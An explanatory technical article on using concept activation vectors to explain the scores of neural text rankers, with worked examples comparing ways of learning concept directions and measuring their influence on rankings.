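# Concept activation vectors for explaining text rankers

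## Text rankers, embeddings and the idea of a concept vector

A concept activation vector (CAV) is a direction in the internal space of a neural network that represents an idea a person can name, such as "striped" or "written as instructions". An analyst learns the direction from examples, then measures how the network's output changes when its internal state moves in that direction. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) proposed the method for image classifiers in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. Researchers later applied it to text rankers, the networks that sort search results.

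Lin, Nogueira and Yates (2020) define the goal of text ranking as producing an ordered list of texts from a collection in response to a query. A text ranker gives each candidate document a relevance score and sorts the documents by it. People use rankers directly in search engines and, increasingly, indirectly through chatbots, many of which answer from passages that a ranker has selected.

### How a ranker reaches a score

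In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give an example with the query "sweet love" and four documents: "Sweet sweet nurse! Love?", "Sweet sorrow", "How sweet is love?" and "Nurse!". Each text becomes a list of numbers with one entry per word. An entry is larger when the word occurs often in that text and smaller when the word is common across the collection. Comparing each document's list with the query's gives 0.747 for the first document and 0.078 for the second. The same arithmetic gives about 0.36 for the third and 0 for the fourth, so the user sees them in the order first, third, second, fourth. Because every entry belongs to a word, anyone can check which words produced a score.

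Neural rankers keep this geometry, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, and change only where the numbers come from. A network splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives each token a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer recalculates every token's numbers using other tokens. The text's embedding is the final list of unlabelled numbers that represents the whole text, and one can picture it as a point in space or as an arrow from the origin to that point. *Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes Alibaba's Qwen3 family, in which the smallest embedding model has 28 layers and produces 1,024 numbers per text, while the largest has 36 layers and produces 4,096.

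Pooling combines many token vectors into one. Suppose the last layer outputs (0, 5), (1, 0) and (2, 1) for a three-token document. Mean pooling averages them to (1, 2), max pooling takes the largest value in each position to give (2, 5), and last-token pooling keeps (2, 1). There is no agreed best method. Mean pooling did best in the tests behind Google's *EmbeddingGemma* (2025), whereas *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) reports that last-token pooling worked best for detecting environmental content and max pooling for social and governance content. The choice matters for concepts because averaging dilutes a signal that only a few tokens carry.

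Most systems compare two embeddings using the dot product or cosine similarity. The dot product multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. For a query at (3, 1) and a document at (1, 2), it is 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the product of the vectors' lengths, so it depends only on the angle between them. In this example it is 0.71. If the network had used last-token pooling, the document would be at (2, 1) and its cosine similarity with the query would be 0.99.

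A dual encoder, also called a bi-encoder, is a ranker that embeds the query and the document separately and then compares the two embeddings. The Qwen3 embedding models, for example, add an end-of-text token to the input, use the last layer's vector at that token as the embedding, and compare embeddings by cosine similarity. Because a document's embedding does not depend on the query, an operator can embed a whole collection in advance and search for the nearest embeddings when a query arrives. *A Survey of Model Architectures in Information Retrieval* (Xu, Mo et al., 2025) associates this design with fast retrieval for that reason.

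A cross-encoder takes the query and document as one text, so query words and document words can affect each other's vectors inside the layers. A small final layer then converts the result into a score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains that this requires a full pass through the network for every query-document pair. Operators therefore tend to use cross-encoders as a second step. In the guide's example, a standard word-matching formula called BM25 fetches 100 candidates and a cross-encoder picks the best ten.

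Large language models can do the same job through a prompt. The Qwen3 reranker receives an instruction, a query and one document, and has to answer "yes" or "no" on whether the document meets the requirements. *BTZSC* (2026), a benchmark that includes this model, gives the score as e^a / (e^a + e^b), where a and b are the model's raw output values (logits) for "yes" and "no", so the model doesn't need to write out its answer. With a = 2 and b = 0, the score is 0.88. Sorting by this probability gives the same order as sorting by a − b, which makes the score easier to analyse. Rankers that judge one document at a time like this are called pointwise.

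### From highlighted words to concepts

Most tools for explaining rankings do so in terms of words. *ir_explain* (Saha, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) collects the main ones in a software library. Some take a single document and list terms with positive or negative weights, according to how each term moved the document up or down the ranking. Others explain why one document ranked above another using rules of thumb, such as that query words should be close together. For the query "exons definition biology", the library compares two web documents in which the query words are on average about 281 and 2,960 positions apart. Other tools approximate an entire ranked list by adding words to the query and running a simple word-matching ranker on the expanded query.

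Suppose a public office's plainly written advice keeps ranking below more formal pages on the same subject. A word-level explanation of one of those formal pages might highlight "pursuant" and "eligibility", but that only tells us about one page. Highlights are poorly suited to showing whether the ranker generally gives official-sounding prose a higher score, because the next official page will use other words and the tone doesn't come from any single word.

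There is reason to suspect such general tendencies. In *Writing Style Matters*, Cao (2024) had GPT-4o rewrite Wikipedia passages in nine styles, then ranked each original and its rewrites by cosine similarity to a real search query that the passage answers. The versions differed in average rank, whereas they should have ranked similarly if style made no difference. Among the five rewrites close to the original in length, most of the newer embedding models ranked the informal one, which used emojis and slang, last. Tone may not be the whole explanation, since Cao's measurements show that the informal version also shared fewer words with the original than the other four did. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) summarises related findings, including sensitivity to document length and to the position of matching terms in the document.

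Concept-based explanations address this kind of general question using two more pieces of mathematics, linear classifiers and gradients. A linear classifier multiplies each entry of a vector by a weight, adds the results and checks whether the sum passes a threshold. With weights (1, −1) and threshold 0, the points (2, 1) and (1, 2) fall on opposite sides of the dividing line, and the weights form a vector at right angles to that line. A gradient is the list of rates at which an output changes as each input entry grows. If the score is the dot product of a document's embedding with the query embedding (3, 1), its gradient with respect to the document's embedding is the query embedding, so raising the document's first entry by 0.1 raises the score by 0.3. In a cross-encoder, the gradient has no such simple form and differs from input to input, but standard software computes it.

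Kim and colleagues started from a similar problem with images. A saliency map colours the pixels that mattered for one picture, so anyone who wants to know whether stripes matter for zebras in general must look through many maps and cannot test for stripes specifically. In their method, the analyst feeds the trained network photographs of striped things (the concept set) and random photographs (the comparison set), records the activations of an inner layer, and trains a linear classifier on them to tell the two sets apart. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary is the concept vector for "striped". The analyst then uses the gradient to check, for each picture of a zebra, whether a tiny step in that direction would raise the network's "zebra" output. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which it would. The network needs no retraining, the concept need not be among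 its labels, and some of the concept sets contained only 30 pictures from a search engine. For a text ranker, the analyst uses passages instead of photographs, and the concept set can be official-sounding passages.

### Present in the embedding, or used for the score

It is easy to confuse whether the concept is present in the embedding, so that a classifier can find it, with whether the ranker uses it to compute the score.

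A probe, which is a small classifier or regression trained on embeddings to see what information they hold, can detect a concept that has no effect on a ranker's scores. Suppose a dual encoder gives each query and document an embedding of three numbers. The third number in a document's embedding records perfectly whether the document consists of instructions, and the third number in every query's embedding is zero. A probe trained on the document embeddings will identify instructions without error, but the score never depends on the third number because the dot product always multiplies it by zero.

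Real networks are messier, but they show the same gap. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives two reasons for it. A probe may detect something that tends to accompany the property rather than the property itself, and later layers may not use what the probe found. Elazar and colleagues tested this in 2021 by removing the information a probe had identified and observing how the model's behaviour changed. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) summarises their result as showing that a probe's performance need not correlate with the property's importance to the task. *ABNIRML* (2020), a set of behavioural tests, hints at the same gap in rankers. Some of the rankers tested gave factually correct answers higher scores, while others built on the same base language model did not. Any knowledge the base model supplied was therefore not automatically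 used for ranking.

The most instructive study for rankers examines a concept close to "written as instructions". In *Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?*, Valentini, Altszyler and Fajcik (2026) suspected that dual encoders learn to prefer certain documents whatever the query, because the people who label training data judge some kinds of text far more often than others. They trained a linear classifier to separate relevant training documents from irrelevant ones using only the document embeddings of a retriever called BGE. On several collections, the classifier could also tell new documents that annotators had marked relevant from random unjudged ones, though on two scientific and medical collections it did little better than chance. Among Stack Exchange answers, the texts it rated highly tended to be theoretical explanations, and those it rated low tended to be practical step-by-step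 guides.

So far the evidence shows only that the information is present. Valentini and colleagues tested whether retrievers use it in one clean experiment and one suggestive comparison. In the experiment, they put the string "[X]" in front of 90% of the relevant training documents and 10% of the others, then trained small retrievers on them. On a test set where the mark carried no information about relevance, relevant documents without it became harder to find. Because the researchers planted this preference themselves, its effect on the ranking is clearly causal. For the full-size retrievers, they matched Wikipedia paragraphs that the classifier rated high with similar ones that it rated low, and had a language model write queries for both. The high-rated paragraphs were substantially easier to find. The gap was considerably smaller with BM25, which learns nothing from relevance labels.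 This suggests that the full-size retrievers use the information, but some unmatched difference between the paragraphs could still be responsible, and the researchers do not make a causal claim.

A concept vector comes from the same kind of classifier as a probe, so a good separation between the two example sets shows only that the concept is present in the model's activations. Kim and colleagues' second step, the gradient, is meant to test whether the model uses the concept.

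### What changes when the model is a ranker

For an image classifier, the TCAV score is calculated as a share of the pictures in one class, such as "zebra". A ranker has no classes, and a document can be an excellent result for one query and useless for another, so an analyst has to choose which query-document pairs to count over. The score may depend on that choice. For example, official-sounding prose might help a document rank for questions about tax but hurt it for questions about soup recipes.

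The input is also a pair of texts, and a concept may belong to the query, the document or the match between them. When Cao varied the style of the queries as well, many of the models favoured documents written in the same style as the query, so whether informality helps or hurts a document depends on the query. The same dependence appears in a dual encoder's dot-product scores. If the concept vector is (1, −1), adding it to a document's embedding raises the score by 2 for a query at (3, 1) and lowers it by 2 for a query at (1, 3). Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation*, argue for this reason that methods which credit one input feature at a time are not enough for similarity scores, and that an explanation has to deal with pairs of features, one from each text. A cross-encoder has no separate document embedding to move, since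 its inner activations already mix the two texts.

Users see the order of the documents but usually not their scores. If a concept adds 0.2 to the score of every document in the list, the order does not change. A contribution of 0.02 can put one document above another when the two are nearly tied. *Faithfully Explaining Rankings in a News Recommender System* (2018) constructs a small example in which a feature has the value zero for an article, and so contributes nothing to its score, but can change the ranking, while another feature cannot. *RankingSHAP* (Heuss, 2024) also treats ranking as inherently contrastive and assigns importance to features over the whole list. For concept vectors, the corresponding quantity is the concept's contribution to the difference between two documents' scores.

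## How a concept vector is learned

An analyst measures this kind of contribution along one vector, so the explanation depends on how that vector was learned. The choice of example texts and the method used to compute the vector from them can both change its direction.

### The recipe

Kim and colleagues' recipe needs little change for text. To get a vector for "written as instructions" from a dual encoder, an analyst would go through these steps:

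1. Collect a concept set, say 100 passages that tell the reader how to do something, and a comparison set of 100 passages that don't.
2. Run every passage through the ranker and record its activations at one layer, for example the 1,024 numbers of the smallest Qwen3 embedding model.
3. Set some passages from both sets aside and train a linear classifier to tell the rest apart.
4. Take the classifier's weights as a vector, which points towards the concept side of the boundary.
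5. Divide the vector by its length. It then has length one, and a step along it is equally long for every concept.
6. Check how often the classifier is right about the passages set aside.

The last step matters because a linear classifier can separate almost any small set of points in a space with many dimensions. It can nearly always split sixty passages of 1,024 numbers each perfectly, whatever labels the analyst gives them, so accuracy on the training passages means little. Kim and colleagues point out that even a random set of pictures yields a vector, so they repeat the training against many comparison sets. The two sets should also be similar in size. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) warn in *α-TCAV* that accuracy can mislead when the sizes are very unequal. For example, with 30 concept passages and 970 others, a classifier that always answers "no" is right 97% of the time.

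Advice on the number of examples varies. PAIR's *Performing Global Model Analysis with TCAV*, a tutorial for Google's model-inspection tool LIT, gives 15 as a rule of thumb. Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025), in *FastCAV*, recommend at least 60, because accuracy in their image networks stayed high with more than 60 examples. PAIR typically recommends using the layer closest to the prediction. In a dual encoder, that layer is the final embedding, which has the added advantage that a document can affect the score only through it.

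The comparison set defines the vector as much as the concept set does. A vector for instructions trained against random passages represents everything that distinguishes the instructional passages from ordinary text, which may include topics such as cookery and home repairs. Kim and colleagues therefore also propose relative vectors, which use examples of a second concept as the comparison set. They note that related concepts such as brown hair and black hair often have overlapping vectors. Training one against the other removes the overlap. If the average activation for brown-haired people is "random + hair + brown" and the average for black-haired people is "random + hair + black", subtracting the second from the first leaves "brown − black".

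PAIR's tutorial does this with text. It takes film-review sentences that contain "actor", makes copies in which only that word is changed to "actress", and trains a vector on the two versions. For the public office whose plain advice ranks below more formal pages, the equivalent would be passages in official wording and the same passages in plain wording.

### Four ways to compute the direction

Suppose each of a ranker's embeddings had only two numbers. Three instruction passages lie at (3, 1), (4, 2) and (5, 0), and three other passages at (1, 1), (0, 2) and (2, 0). The averages are (4, 1) and (1, 1). Subtracting the second from the first gives (3, 0), and dividing by its length gives the concept vector (1, 0). Passages farther to the right are more like instructions.

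The classifier is usually a support vector machine (SVM), which places the boundary to make the gap between the two sets as wide as possible. A vertical line at 2.5 separates the six passages with a gap of 1. The sloping line on which the two numbers add up to 3 separates them with a gap of 1.41, so the SVM's vector is (0.71, 0.71). This vector is 45 degrees away from the difference of the averages, although both directions separate the passages without error. The passages at (4, 2) and (5, 0) do not affect the SVM's vector, because only the points nearest the boundary determine it.

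Logistic regression chooses the weights that make the correct labels most probable, usually with a penalty on large weights. With a strong penalty, the direction it learns from these six passages is close to (1, 0). As the penalty weakens, the direction turns towards the SVM's. The direction therefore depends on the penalty strength, which many analysts leave at its default.

In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) recommend using the difference between the averages instead of training a classifier. They call this a pattern-based CAV, or PatternCAV. FastCAV subtracts the average of all the examples from the average of the concept examples. Here the overall average is (2.5, 1), so the result is (1.5, 0), which again becomes (1, 0) when scaled to length 1. FastCAV and PatternCAV always point in the same direction because the overall average lies on the line between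 the two group averages.

Schmalwasser and colleagues timed FastCAV against an SVM on image networks whose layers produce from about 140,000 to almost 1.9 million numbers per image. FastCAV was 46 times faster on average and up to 64 times faster. For one vision network, it computed a vector in 1.1 seconds, while the SVM took 50.5. The speedup matters much less for a text embedding with a few thousand numbers, unless the analyst needs vectors for thousands of concepts.

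How closely the two methods agree matters more for text. The average cosine similarity between FastCAV and SVM vectors was between 0.81 and 0.90, depending on the network, which corresponds to angles of roughly 26 to 36 degrees. Two unrelated directions in such large spaces are almost at right angles, so this is close agreement, but the vectors are not interchangeable. Schmalwasser and colleagues attribute the agreement to the number of dimensions. When there are far more dimensions than examples, most examples help fix the SVM's boundary, so it behaves rather like an average over all of them. In the layers they checked, between 52% and almost 100% of the examples in a set helped fix the boundary. An analyst with several hundred passages and a 1,024-number embedding doesn't have far more dimensions than examples, and so shouldn't assume the same agreement.

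The choice of method seems to make little difference for detecting concepts in text. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) tested 17 text concepts in three language models using AUROC, the probability that a random concept passage scores higher than a random comparison passage (guessing gives 0.5). The difference of averages reached 0.737 and logistic regression 0.731. But two vectors can detect a concept equally well and still point in quite different directions, as the six passages show.

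### Why a classifier's weights can point away from the concept

The formula for linear discriminant analysis, a classical relative of these classifiers, shows the problem. It gives the direction Σ⁻¹(m₁ − m₀), where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of the concept set and the comparison set, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the coordinates vary together within each set.

If the averages are the same as before but, across many passages, both coordinates have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8 within each set, the inverse of Σ is proportional to a matrix with 1 on the diagonal and −0.8 elsewhere. Multiplying this matrix by the difference of the averages, (3, 0), gives a vector proportional to (1, −0.8), which is about 39 degrees away from that difference.

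A weight of −0.8 on the second coordinate can still help separate the two sets, even though that coordinate has the same average in both. Suppose the second coordinate tracks the length of a passage, while the first responds to both instructions and length. Subtracting 0.8 times the second from the first cancels much of the variation due to length. The averages remain 3 apart, but the standard deviation within each set falls from 1 to 0.6. The sets are now five standard deviations apart instead of three, so the classifier makes fewer mistakes.

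However, a vector that detects a concept better can be a worse direction to move in. A step along (1, −0.8) changes the length coordinate as well as the instruction coordinate. Suppose a ranker's score doesn't depend on the instruction coordinate and falls as the length coordinate grows. The score rises along (1, −0.8), so an analyst would wrongly conclude that the ranker rewards instructions, whereas the score correctly stays the same along (1, 0).

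Pahde and colleagues call such unrelated variation a distractor and demonstrate its effect in a simulation much like this one. They built a two-dimensional classifier that was insensitive to a concept by design, then rotated the distractor. The difference of averages gave a sensitivity of zero at every angle, while the SVM's result changed with the angle. They found a related problem when they changed the units by multiplying the concept's coordinate by 1,000. Logistic regression then needed a far smaller weight on that coordinate, so the vector turned away from the concept even though the concept's coordinate now had the largest values in the data.

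They then tested trained image networks by comparing the same picture with and without a concept. To make these pairs, they stamped dates on pictures of skin lesions, brightened X-rays of hands, and generated cartoon birds with exchangeable parts. In a network with 13 convolutional layers, the difference of averages was closer to the true direction than the SVM's direction was, at every layer and for all three datasets, although the SVM separated the examples better. The test defines the true direction as the change in activations when the concept appears. This is itself a difference between activations, so the test somewhat favours the method that subtracts averages. It is still a sensible test if the question is how a document's score changes when the document takes on the concept.

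Walker (2024) shows in *Concept Boundary Vectors* that a vector trained on toy data can rotate considerably away from its best position while the classification loss stays low. Good accuracy therefore only loosely determines the vector's direction.

The difference of averages can still mislead, because it contains everything that differs on average between the two sets, whether or not it belongs to the concept. Suppose the instruction passages are also longer, so that their average is 2.4 higher in the second coordinate. The difference of averages becomes (3, 2.4), which is tilted about 39 degrees towards length, while the discriminant formula now returns (1, 0). The difference of averages therefore needs well-matched examples, whereas a classifier can partly correct for badly matched ones. Pahde and colleagues suggest using classifier weights to decide whether a concept is present in an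 input, and the difference of averages for uses that depend on an accurate direction. Measuring a concept's influence on a score is one of those uses.

### Choices that text forces

With text, the analyst has to choose a pooling rule, and Agarwal compared 19 of them. The best rule, one of a group that pools over windows of tokens, had an average AUROC of 0.780, against 0.770 for the plain mean and 0.764 for the last token. The first token scored 0.502, no better than guessing, because in these models it is a start marker with no information about the passage. The differences among the leading rules look small partly because six concepts were easy for nearly all of them. On moderately difficult concepts, the best rule beat the last token by 0.04 to 0.11.

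Findings about particular rules don't transfer well between studies. Max pooling ranked fifteenth of the 19 here, although it worked best for the social and governance concepts in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*. Text length may explain the difference. That study used sentences, whereas most of Agarwal's passages had 300 to 500 tokens, and a stray value is more likely to set the maximum in a longer text.

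For a ranker, there is good reason to use the vector that the ranker itself turns into a score. In a dual encoder, this is the pooled embedding. In many cross-encoders, it is the final activation of [CLS], a special token at the start of the input whose vector serves as a summary. The analyst should then learn and apply the concept vector at that same position. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) uses separately trained concept vectors for [CLS], on the grounds that its activations occupy a different space from those of ordinary tokens.

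In a cross-encoder, the analyst must pair each concept passage with a query to get activations. If the instruction passages are paired with queries they answer and the comparison passages with random queries, the classifier can separate the two sets by relevance, and the resulting vector will affect the score for that reason. The analyst can avoid this by using the same mix of queries and the same share of relevant pairs in both sets. In a dual encoder, the analyst can use documents alone, but a concept in queries needs a separate vector trained on query embeddings.

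The analyst must also decide whether to write artificial examples or collect real ones. The tutorial for Captum, an open-source interpretability library, uses artificial examples with a small network that classifies the sentiment of film reviews. The examples for the concept "positive adjectives" are words and short phrases such as "fantastic" and "so good", padded with full stops to seven tokens, the network's input length. The adjectives appear at different positions so that the vector won't depend on position. For comparison, the tutorial trains a separate vector against each of five sets of random lines from poems.

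This gives the analyst control over the wording, but one set consists largely of full stops and the other of verse, so a classifier could tell them apart without using the adjectives. Neutral words in the same filler would make a better comparison set. The examples also show that analysts need to read a concept set before using it, since the supposedly positive words include "grotesque".

The concept set can also come from real text. In LIT's example, the user searches a set of film-review sentences for "acting", "actor" or "actress", saves the 28 matches as the concept set, and selects the [CLS] activation of a BERT sentiment classifier. The software compares the matches with randomly chosen sentences. Real sentences resemble what the model normally processes, but they also have properties unrelated to the concept. PAIR gives the example of a dataset in which every review that mentions music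 is glowing. A "music" vector learned from those reviews would also represent praise. The remedy is a comparison set that shares the unwanted property, in this case glowing reviews that don't mention music.

Two related concepts in Agarwal's benchmark show how much the comparison set matters. For "bureaucratic", the concept passages come from US bills and the comparison passages from Yelp reviews. The average AUROC was 0.94, but a classifier could achieve that by recognising text about restaurants. For "legal formality", the concept passages come from court opinions, EU law and US bills, and each comparison passage is the same text with the legal markers removed or put into plain language. The two versions differ in length by at most 25 tokens, and the average AUROC was 0.41. Different sources don't explain every high score, since "planning" reached 0.96 with concept and comparison passages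 from the same three sources.

Agarwal concludes that the chosen layer does not hold legal formality in a usable form. That may be right, but a missing concept should produce a score close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, and 0.41 is below that. One possible cause is the way the passages were split into training and test sets. If a passage is in the training set and its near-identical rewrite is in the test set, the classifier has learned the opposite label for almost the same point. Keeping both versions in the same set would avoid this problem.

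Matching for topic is especially important for a ranker because relevance scores depend heavily on topic. If a "bureaucratic" vector partly encodes legislation as opposed to restaurants, it will raise the scores of many documents for queries about law, regardless of how tone affects the ranker's scores.

### Checking the vector

Much of this was easier with images. Kim and colleagues managed with as few as 30 pictures, and they could also see what a vector had captured. They started from a random image and adjusted its pixels to push the activations as far as possible along the vector. The vectors for knitted fabric, corgis and Siberian huskies produced recognisable patterns of each. The same procedure does not readily produce a readable passage, because text changes one whole token at a time, while pixels can change by tiny amounts.

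Their other check, which does carry over to text, was to sort new pictures by cosine similarity to the vector and inspect both ends of the list. When they sorted pictures of stripes by a vector for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, which suggests that the vector encoded suits and ties. An analyst can sort a collection of passages in the same way and read the top and bottom twenty.

The passages in the sorted list must not be the ones used to build the vector. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, explains that a text inflates its own score on a vector it helped to build. For example, if 30 unrelated texts have activations of length one, all at right angles to each other, each text still has a cosine similarity of 0.18 with the average of the 30 because it is included in that average. A new, equally unrelated text would score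 about zero. Gangloff therefore recalculates the vector without a text before scoring that text on it.

Researchers can also check a concept vector in a generative language model by adding it to the model's activations and reading the text the model produces. Gangloff tried this with vectors for mathematical concepts and found only weak effects. In texts about a closely related concept, adding the vector raised the frequency of the name of the vector's concept from 0.51 to at most 0.73 per 100 words, and a second language model did not judge the texts to be more about that concept. This check cannot be used on a ranker because a ranker does not generate text.

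### What one direction leaves out

The method also assumes that a single direction can represent the concept. Crabbé and van der Schaar, in *Concept Activation Regions* (2022), explain why this can fail even in a network that works well. An image classifier learns to separate tigers, lions, cows and zebras, but its training doesn't require it to put the striped animals on one side. Suppose tigers lie at (1, 1), zebras at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1). Each animal is easy to separate from the rest, but no straight line has both striped animals on one side and both plain ones on the other. The striped animals and the plain ones both average to (0, 0), so the difference of averages is zero and gives no concept vector. A ranker could have the same problem with the concept of instructions if it placed recipes and software manuals in separate clusters with other kinds of text between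 them.

Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the direction with a region. Their classifier labels a new example using the concept and comparison examples closest to it, so the region can consist of several clusters. With 200 examples in each set, the classifier was substantially more accurate than a linear one on held-out digits, heartbeats and birds, particularly in the later layers. However, a region doesn't give the analyst a single direction to move along. Crabbé and van der Schaar also replace the TCAV score with the share of a class's examples that fall inside the region. This share agrees better with human labels of which examples show the concept, but it measures whether the concept is present, not whether the network uses it.

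Some relations between concepts are also missing from these vectors. Gangloff studied this in mathematics because its concepts have exact definitions. A field, for example, is one kind of ring. A language model wrote up to 90 short texts about each of 201 concepts, with instructions not to name the concept. The vector for each concept was the average last-token activation of its texts minus the average over all concepts.

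The vectors reflected how closely two concepts were related, since a text about one scored higher on the other's vector when fewer steps of definition separated them. But the vectors did not show which concept included the other. A text about fields is also about rings, so it should score higher on "ring" than a text about rings does on "field". This was true for only 54% to 59% of 520 such pairs, and the margin of error included the 50% expected by chance. Simple word counts separated the texts of different concepts better than the vectors did, with an AUROC of 0.98 against 0.72 to 0.79. Anyone building a concept vector for a ranker can also compare it with word counts to check whether it captures more than vocabulary.

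The language models did have the missing information. A probe could separate true statements of the form "x is a c" from near misses, with an AUROC of about 0.85 in the smaller of two models and 0.98 in the larger. The difference-of-averages method also captured some of it after Gangloff changed the examples. Gangloff built the new vectors from questions such as whether a given object is a group, took the activation at the object's name, and used questions about objects that are not groups as the comparison set. On questions about objects not used to build the vectors, the AUROC rose from around 0.5 to between 0.82 and 0.89. The models were the same throughout, so the original vectors had missed the relation because of their texts, token position and comparison set.

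## How a concept's influence on a ranking score is measured

The analyst can use a concept vector to measure how sensitive the relevance score is to the concept. Kim and colleagues use two quantities, one for a single image and one for a whole class. Both have direct equivalents for rankers, but they are less informative for the most common kinds of ranker than for an image classifier. Explaining why one document ranks above another requires a third quantity.

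### Concept sensitivity and the TCAV score

Concept sensitivity is how fast the output changes as the activation moves along the concept vector. Write h(a) for the output that the network computes from the activation a, and v for a concept vector of length one. Kim and colleagues define the sensitivity as the limit of

(h(a + εv) − h(a)) / ε

as ε shrinks to zero. This equals the dot product of v with the gradient of h. If the gradient for some picture is (0.5, 2) and v is (1, 0), the sensitivity is 0.5, so a step of 0.01 along v raises the output by about 0.005. In an image classifier, h is the logit of one class, such as "zebra".

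The TCAV score is the share of pictures in a class that have positive sensitivity to the concept. If the sensitivity to stripes is positive for 80 of 100 zebra pictures, the score is 0.8. Schnoor and colleagues interpret a score near 1 as a mostly positive influence, near 0.5 as neutral, and near 0 as mostly negative.

That reading can mislead because the count uses only the sign of each sensitivity. A concept that strongly raises half the outputs and strongly lowers the other half also scores 0.5, though it is not neutral. A score of 0 is also ambiguous, because a concept with a sensitivity of exactly zero everywhere gets the same score as one that lowers every output. This would happen in the three-number dual encoder from the first section, where every query has a zero in the position that records instructions.

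For a ranker, h is the relevance score of a query and a document. The analyst replaces the class with a set of query-document pairs, such as one query paired with each of its top 100 documents, or 500 queries each paired with their own top 100. The results below for rankers follow algebraically from these definitions, not from experiments.

### Dual encoders that use a dot product

In a dual encoder, the score of a document embedding d for a query embedding q is q·d. Its gradient with respect to d is q, so the sensitivity to a concept with vector v is q·v. This does not depend on d, so every document has the same sensitivity for a given query. For example, if v = (1, 0) and q = (2, 1), the sensitivity is 2 for every document.

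The TCAV score over one query's documents can therefore only be 0 or 1. Over several queries, it is the share of query-document pairs whose query has a positive q·v, so it describes the queries and not the documents. For example, the queries (2, 1), (1, 2) and (−1, 2) have sensitivities of 2, 1 and −1. With ten documents per query, the TCAV score is 20/30, or 0.67. With 80 documents for the third query and ten for each of the others, the score drops to 0.2, although the ranker is the same. Counting each query once keeps the score from depending on the number of documents per query.

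Moving every document the same distance along v changes every score equally and leaves the order the same, so a positive sensitivity does not show that the concept affects the order. If only one document moves, it can overtake others. For example, with a sensitivity of 2, a document whose score is 1 below another's needs to move 0.5 along v to draw level.

When the concept vector is the difference of averages, q·v equals the average score of the concept passages for that query, minus the average score of the comparison passages, divided by the distance between the two average vectors. In the example from the previous section, the average vectors were (4, 1) and (1, 1), which are 3 apart. For the query (2, 1), the average scores are 9 and 3, so q·v is (9 − 3) / 3 = 2. An analyst could learn the same thing by running the query against both sets of passages and comparing the scores. If the instruction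 passages are mostly recipes, the sensitivity will therefore be high for any query about cooking.

Göpfert, Haig and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Personalized Semantics for Soft Attributes in Recommender Systems*, used a dual encoder to recommend films, with users in place of queries and films in place of documents. The dot product of the user and film embeddings predicts the user's rating. They learned concept vectors for tags such as "violent" and noted that the sensitivity of ratings to a concept differs from user to user. They also noted that if violence is a direction in the final embedding space, the model can only represent a user as preferring the most violent films or the least violent ones, not somewhat violent ones. Similarly, a dot-product ranker cannot score moderately formal pages highest for a query if formality is a single direction in its document embeddings.

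To let the sensitivity differ between films, Göpfert and colleagues learned the vector from a hidden layer of the network that embeds the films. The later layers can change the vector's direction differently for each film. On MovieLens ratings and tags, the hidden-layer vectors ranked tagged films above untagged ones in 82.0% of held-out comparisons, compared with 80.3% for vectors from the final embedding. The improvement is small, and the layer may not have caused it, because they trained a different kind of recommender for each type of vector.

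### What puts one document above another

All documents share the same sensitivity, so the concept's effect on their scores differs only because they contain different amounts of the concept. The dot product is the sum of two parts. The first, (q·v)(d·v), is the query's component along v times the document's, and it is the concept's contribution to the document's score. The second comes from all directions at right angles to v. The concept's contribution has one factor from the query and one from the document, which fits the argument of Opitz and colleagues that an explanation of similarity has to pair features of one text with features of the other.

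For two documents A and B, the concept's contribution to A's lead is

(q·v)((A − B)·v).

Suppose someone asks how to file a tax return. The query embedding is (2, 1), and v = (1, 0) stands for "written as instructions". Document A, a step-by-step guide, lies at (3, 1), and document B, an article on tax law, lies at (1, 4).

| | From the concept | From everything else | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the guide | 6 | 1 | 7 |
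| B, the article | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| A's lead | 4 | −3 | 1 |

The guide scores 1 higher than the article. The concept adds 4 to this difference and everything else subtracts 3, so the article would rank higher without the concept. Neither the sensitivity of 2 nor the TCAV score of 1 shows this, because both are the same for the two documents. The concept's contribution also depends on which documents are compared. If B had the same component along v as A, the concept would contribute nothing to the difference, however sensitive the score was to it.

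"Without the concept" means an arithmetic change to the embeddings. If an editor rewrote the guide as continuous prose, the other coordinates of its embedding would probably change too, so the new score could differ from the one the table implies.

The contribution is also only as reliable as the vector. The SVM in the previous section learned (0.71, 0.71) from the same six passages whose difference of averages was (1, 0). With the SVM's vector, the query's component is 2.12 and the difference between the documents is −0.71, so the contribution is −1.5, and the concept now appears to lower the guide's score relative to the other document's.

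Sensitivity can also change sign. For the query (1, 2), the mean-difference vector gives a sensitivity of 1.00. The discriminant vector from the example with correlated coordinates, (1, −0.8), becomes (0.781, −0.625) at unit length and gives −0.47, so the TCAV score over all documents drops from 1 to 0. In that example, the average instruction passage scores 6 for this query and the average comparison passage scores 3, so the positive sign describes the ranker's behaviour better. Pahde and colleagues warn that classifier weights may produce arbitrary TCAV scores for this reason. The risk is greater in a dot-product ranker than in most classifiers, because one wrong sign affects every document.

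### Cosine similarity

Many dual encoders use cosine similarity, where the length of the document embedding no longer matters. Moving a document along v now has two effects: it changes the dot product and it changes the length by which the ranker divides. The sensitivity is

(cos(q, v) − cos(q, d) × cos(d, v)) / |d|,

where |d| is the length of d. This does depend on the document. For the tax query, it is about −0.014 for the guide and 0.179 for the article, so the TCAV score over the two documents falls from 1 to 0.5.

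The sign is negative for the guide because the guide is already closer to the direction of v than the query is. The guide lies at 18 degrees from v, the query at 27 and the article at 76. A step along v turns both documents towards v, which brings the article closer to the query but moves the guide further from it. Cosine similarity is highest when a document has the same proportion of the concept as the query, so adding more of the concept can lower the score.

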